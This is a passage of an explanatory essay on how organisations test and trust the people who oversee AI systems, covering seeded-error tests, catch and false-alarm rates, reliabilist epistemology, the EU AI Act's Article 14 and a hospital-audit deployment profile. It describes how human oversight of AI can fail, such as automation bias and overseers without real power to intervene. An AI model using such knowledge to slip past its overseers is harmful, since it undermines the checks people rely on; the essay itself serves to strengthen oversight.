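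The study's eight tutors would see 40 conversations a week if each reviewed five. Even if one in ten contained a seeded error, the tutors would need about 15 weeks to see 59 seeded errors, which is longer than the study lasted. A separate test set would suit such a team better. If overseers choose what to review, as the tutors liked to do, the items they see no longer represent the system's work, so the organisation should assign some items at random and calculate its error rates from those.

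### When to test again and what to record

Some changes call for a new test before the organisation relies on further verdicts:

- **A new version of the overseen system or the aid**, including a change to its instructions or to what it displays.
- **A change in the cases**, such as a new subject, language or type of user.
- **A change in the workload**, such as longer sessions, tighter deadlines or more items per person.
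- **New overseers**, or experienced ones returning after a long break.
- **A serious error that somebody finds after an overseer approved the work.**

Other changes are gradual, and the organisation has to look for them in its records. Overseers may spend less time on each item, approve a larger share or open fewer of the aid's sources. These changes could also result from growing skill or improvements in the system being overseen, so they are reasons to test and not proof that the overseers have become less reliable. Because reliability might decline without any of these signs, the organisation should also test at fixed intervals.

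For every item, the record should include the version of the overseen system, the overseer's verdict and confidence, the correct answer if anyone learns it, and whether the error was seeded. Further details help to trace a miss to its source:

| Possible source | What to record | Pattern that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Who reviewed the item, their experience, and what they opened or checked | One person misses errors that colleagues catch with the same display |
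| Aid | Its version, whether it was on, and exactly what it displayed | Most people miss the error with the aid's display but catch it without |
| Workload | Time spent, time since the last break, items already reviewed, and items waiting | The same people miss more late in a session or when many items are waiting |

A single miss may fit all three rows. Suppose that at the end of a long day, an overseer approves a report with a missing safety check after the aid flagged no problem. The organisation can give the same report to several colleagues, some with the aid's original display and some without it, some early in the day and some late. If nearly everyone with the display misses the problem at any hour, retraining the first overseer will not help.

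These comparisons are reliable only if difficult items are spread evenly across times and people. If overseers leave the hardest reports until last, misses caused by difficulty will look as if they were caused by tiredness, so the software should put at least some items in random order. The organisation also needs a written standard for what counts as an error. Without one, as the tutors found, two careful people can disagree about the same conversation, and one of them will be recorded as having missed something.

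## Deciding whether the overseer's judgements can be trusted

An organisation that keeps testing its overseers collects catch rates, false-alarm rates and records of individual misses. Someone, perhaps a manager, a regulator or a patient, then has to decide whether these results justify acting on an overseer's next verdict. Nobody has checked that verdict, and the person deciding usually did not see how the overseer reached it.

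### Reliable processes

Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism in 1979. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), he observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true ones. He concluded that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields a high proportion of true beliefs. The theory leaves the required proportion vague, but it must be well above half and need not be 100%.

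For a belief inferred from other beliefs to be justified, those other beliefs must also be justified, because good reasoning from bad premises can still go wrong. An overseer might reason carefully from an aid's summary of a long record, but if the aid often leaves out important events, the overseer's conclusion is not justified.

The philosopher Laurence BonJour objected to process reliabilism with the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Through this power, Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York. The theory seems to imply that his belief is justified, but BonJour thinks it clearly isn't. An overseer with an excellent but untested aid is in much the same position as Norman. Even if the theory is right about him, an organisation can't act on an overseer's reliability without evidence of it.

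### Choosing which process to assess

A single judgement can also be described as the product of many different processes, each with its own success rate. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the example of Smith, who sees a maple tree through a window and believes it is a maple. Smith's belief comes from a visual process, which is fairly reliable. It also comes from recognising a characteristic maple leaf, which is more reliable, and from classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually unreliable because most solid obstructions, unlike the window, are not transparent. Reliabilism can't be used to assess Smith's belief until someone chooses among these descriptions.

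Conee and Feldman require a principled rule for choosing how to describe the process, so nobody may pick a description case by case to get the desired answer. The rule must also give plausible results and must not bring in another standard, for instance by defining the process as "belief based on adequate evidence". They look for one in common sense, science and context, and conclude that the prospects are "worse than bleak".

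Take an invented overseer, Leila, who works for a housing association. An AI system summarises gas-safety inspection reports, and Leila checks each summary against the full report. Her aid marks sentences in the summary that may not match the report. One of her approvals fits all of these descriptions:

| Process | Errors caught in tests |
|---|---|
| Housing staff checking AI-written summaries | 75% |
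| Leila checking summaries with her aid | 84% |
| Leila checking for wrong details with her aid | 97% |
| Leila checking for omissions with her aid | 70% |

A manager who wanted to rely on Leila could quote 97%, and a critic could quote 70%. The association can prevent this by specifying the task, the people, the aid and the procedure before anyone sees the results, and by reporting separate figures for kinds of error that are likely to differ. This is enough for a practical decision, because the association needs to know only about the work it plans to give Leila. It does not solve the philosophical problem, since nothing makes one description uniquely correct.

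### When a third party may accept a verdict

Computational reliabilism extends Goldman's theory to beliefs that people form with the help of simulations, algorithms and AI. Ferrario and colleagues apply it to a person and an AI who work together under a fixed procedure, and treat the two as one process. A third party is justified in accepting the pair's output if and only if that process is reliable for the task. Since nobody can observe reliability directly, the third party has to judge it from three families of indicators:

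| Family | Examples from the framework | What the association could check |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Accuracy, corrected errors, stability, results for subgroups | Leila's catch rate for each kind of error |
| Fit with the standards of the field | A well-defined task, relevant evidence, acceptable trade-offs between errors | Whether gas engineers agree on what a summary must include |
| Social and institutional practice | Training, monitoring, accountability, control of updates | Whether anyone tells Leila when the aid changes |

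Complementarity, where the overseer and the AI do better together than either does alone, belongs to the first family. A record of it is evidence that each contributes something. But a pair can be reliable without it. An overseer who accepted every answer from an AI that never made mistakes would always be right, though the pair could not outperform the AI. Complementarity also doesn't guarantee reliability, since a poor overseer and a poor aid can achieve it.

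Ferrario and colleagues illustrate the third party's position with two students, Jack and Lloyd. Jack does mathematics exercises with an unreliable chatbot. He asks it for alternative calculations, checks them against textbooks, and often catches its mistakes. This record gives Lloyd, who has forgotten to do the homework, some reason to accept Jack's answers. The reason is weak because nobody has validated the chatbot for mathematics and no institution vouches for it.

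In another example from Ferrario and colleagues, Clarice, a forensic examiner, uses a software tool to compare voices on recordings. Together they perform only slightly better than the more accurate of the two would alone, and each extra check delays investigations. The laboratory's results are trustworthy mainly because it uses the tool only in validated conditions, has colleagues review the work, and declines to answer when a recording is unsuitable. Ferrario and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the reduction in error with the time and money it requires, and asking whether the institution considers that rate of improvement worthwhile.

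The framework does not specify how much weight each family deserves, so an organisation could try to make up for a poor catch rate with impressive training records. That would be a mistake, because good governance makes a measured catch rate more likely to last but can't turn a low rate into a high one.

### A good record with a new aid

Suppose Leila has a long record of catching 97% of wrong details, and then the supplier replaces her AI aid. Ferrario and colleagues identify a process by its task, procedure and AI, while allowing the people to vary. By that definition, Leila is now part of a new process, and her record belongs to the old one. But they also say that updates weaken the evidence for a process, as if the same process continued. They don't say how large a change has to be to create a new process, so the generality problem returns.

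Part of an overseer's record with an old aid may still be informative if it separates the errors the aid flagged from those it missed. Suppose Leila caught all 60 of the errors that the old aid flagged and 37 of the 40 that it missed. If she keeps those rates with the new aid, she will catch between 92.5% and 100% of errors, however many it flags. A colleague who only repeated the old aid's warnings would catch only the errors that the new aid flags.

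This reasoning assumes that the errors the new aid misses are no harder to spot and that Leila keeps looking for them. She might stop if the new aid seemed very good. The association should therefore test Leila with the new aid before relying on the pair, and meanwhile keep the old aid or have someone else check her approvals.

### Power to intervene

Even an overseer whose verdicts are reliable may fail to prevent harm. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

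- **Causal power:** the overseer can change the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation, the risks and the available actions.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can choose an action and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

They regard the first three as sufficient for moral responsibility, so they summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

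Tests of catch rates mostly measure epistemic access, but an overseer also needs causal power. Someone who can only watch a system lacks it, as does someone with what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a right to object that everyone ignores. If Leila caught 95% of flawed summaries, but the repairs team had already acted on four in five of those when she objected, she would prevent only 19% of the errors from having an effect. A colleague who caught 70% and objected in time nine times out of ten would prevent 63%.

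The power an overseer needs depends on the work. Sterz and colleagues suggest that someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing an AI that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation. They also point out that a job can undermine self-control, for example if watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is too dull for anyone to stay focused.

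An organisation can test an overseer's causal power by recording, for each objection, whether the system stopped, how long that took and who, if anyone, overruled the overseer. The overseer's intentions are harder to test, but the organisation can at least check whether it penalises people for delaying work. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

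### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable overseers to:

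- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- intervene, or bring the system safely to a halt.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, applies the requirements from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems in use before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

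The list covers what overseers should know and what they should have the power to do, but Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, no limit on over-reliance and no schedule for testing overseers. A company could teach its staff about automation bias without measuring how often they accept wrong outputs. Technical standards might fill some of these gaps, but delays in preparing them are one of the reasons stated in the amending regulation for changing the Act.

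The strictest rule in Article 14 covers systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Their errors may not be independent if both people use the same aid, and the article does not specify how to check this.

Article 14 would not cover many of the overseers in the experiments described earlier, such as programmers reviewing code, unless the system they reviewed was high-risk. Organisations therefore often have to set their own standard of evidence, and even where Article 14 does apply, they may need a stricter standard than the law requires.

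### From a test score to a decision

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, proposed that people who use a test score should set out the argument that leads from the score to their decision. The argument has four steps, and each needs its own evidence: the score records the performance correctly, it represents how the person would do on similar tasks, performance on those tasks predicts performance in real use, and performance in real use justifies the decision.

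Leila's employer wants to know whether it can act on her approvals without a second check. Before testing her, it decides that she must miss fewer than 10% of wrong details and fewer than 10% of omissions, because either could leave a tenant with a dangerous boiler. It also decides that she may return no more than 15% of sound summaries. The results are:

| Test items | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong details that the aid flagged | 60 of 60 caught |
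| Wrong details that the aid missed | 37 of 40 caught |
| Omissions, which the aid cannot flag | 70 of 100 caught |
| Sound summaries | 24 of 300 returned |

Leila might send back a flawed summary for the wrong reason, so two raters check whether each comment identifies the planted error. Gas engineers also confirm that every planted error is actually an error.

The summaries come from many inspectors and kinds of building, so the result does not depend on a few unusual reports. Leila missed 3 of 100 wrong details, so we can be 95% confident that her miss rate on similar items is below about 7.6%. Her miss rate for omissions is probably between 21% and 40%. The test was probably harder than her job in one respect, because it contained more errors that the aid missed than she would meet at work.

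Leila knew she was taking a test, and flaws were common in it, so her results may not carry over to real use. The association therefore plants 59 wrong details among 3,000 summaries that she reviews over 15 weeks of normal work. She catches 58, so her miss rate there is below about 8%. Engineers also reread 500 summaries she has approved and find four errors, all omissions.

The software holds back every summary until Leila approves it, so she can stop a faulty one from being released. She meets the standard for catching wrong details but not for catching omissions. If one summary in 100 contains a wrong detail and she misses 10% of these, about one approved summary in 900 will still contain one.

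The association can therefore rely on Leila's approval as evidence that a summary contains no wrong details, but someone else has to check for missing hazards. This conclusion applies to English-language gas-safety reports, the current versions of the summariser and the aid, and a workload of about 40 summaries a day. It does not apply to electrical reports or to Leila's colleagues.

Strong evidence at one step cannot make up for missing evidence at another. If the association had planted a thousand errors in the test but never measured Leila at work, it would know her test performance very precisely but would still have to guess how well she performs on the job.

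### Reporting reliability together with its cost

The association also needs to know how much human work a given level of reliability takes. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a deployment profile that reports the combined reliability of an AI system and its human reviewers, the share of cases people must review, the cost, and the conditions under which the result holds.

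Their example is auditing hospital records. An AI agent reads a patient's record, answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and states its confidence. The hospital accepts confident answers and sends the rest to a clinician. If *c* is the share of answers accepted without review, *a* is their accuracy and *h* is the clinicians' accuracy on the remaining cases, then

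reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h.

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 cases. They used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system and the other half to test it. To qualify, a system and its reviewers had to be reliable on at least 76% of cases, and the lower 95% confidence limit, not just the estimate, had to reach that target. The results for four systems were:

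| AI system | Cases sent to people | Estimated reliability | Lower limit | Lowest reviewer accuracy that would qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | None |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate alone on the first half of the cases (72.5% and 72.8%). Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. If running the agent costs £1 a case and a review costs £20, the average cost per case is £6.92 with Sonnet 5 and £8.84 with GPT-5.4. GLM-5.2 needed very little review but did not qualify, because its estimate was barely above the target.

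No clinician reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, which may be optimistic because reviewers would receive the cases the AI found hardest. The last column of the table shows how much the results depend on that assumption. If reviewers were right only 75% of the time, Sonnet 5 would still qualify, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-Luna would not. A hospital would therefore have to measure its own reviewers' accuracy, with whatever aid they use, on the kinds of cases they would receive.

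The organisation also has to update the profile when the system changes. If only the target or the price of a review changes, the organisation can recalculate the profile from existing records. If the agent, its tools or the mix of cases changes materially, Chatrath and colleagues require the organisation to run the agent again and repeat the qualification.

### Who tests the test?

Leila's result depends on the people who planted the errors, the engineers who confirmed them and the raters who read her comments. Some of these people may have used AI tools. If the association tests them as well, it will need other judges, and someone could ask for evidence about their reliability too.

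A similar regress arises in philosophy, where each belief needs another justified belief to support it. Goldman's theory stops it by letting the chain begin with a reliable process, such as perception, that does not start from other beliefs. Olsson explains that the regress does not arise for reliabilists who deny that knowledge requires a justified belief. Neither answer is enough for the association because, even if Leila's verdicts come from a reliable process, the association has to show that they do before relying on them.

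Adding another layer of supervision does not necessarily help. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers: people who correct individual outputs as they appear, people who look for problems across many outputs, and people who enforce rules and contracts. People in the later layers can catch the first layer's mistakes if they have other evidence, such as what happened to patients. If they read only the first layer's reports, they will probably repeat its mistakes.

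An overseer's judgements are best checked against a source of truth that does not depend on another judgement of the same kind. For example, an engineer can test the boiler and a programmer can run the code. Such checks may be slow or expensive, and people still have to choose what to measure, but a plausible summary cannot change the result. For many judgements about research or ethics, no such check exists.

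When a tester can't check an overseer's judgements directly, they can combine several indirect checks that are likely to fail in different ways. If every check misses the same 2% of errors, the combined miss rate will be at least 2% however many checks are used. The tester should therefore add a check that uses different evidence rather than have another person read the same page.

A third reply is to limit the claim. Chatrath and colleagues do this by stating the reviewer accuracy each result requires, so a hospital can test that assumption. This avoids overstating a result but adds no evidence. An organisation would gain nothing by limiting every claim to cases like those in the test if it then used the overseer on everything.

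Independent sources of truth give the strongest support, and diverse checks can extend it to cases where those sources are too slow or costly. Both still require bounded claims, because some assumption always remains untested. The association needs to keep checking its checks only as long as the answer could change its decision. If the raters had wrongly credited Leila with two catches, she would have missed 5 wrong details out of 100. Her true miss rate could then have been slightly above 10%, and she would have failed, so it is worth having someone else mark her 97 catches again. A few marking mistakes on omissions would not matter, since she missed 30 and would have failed anyway.
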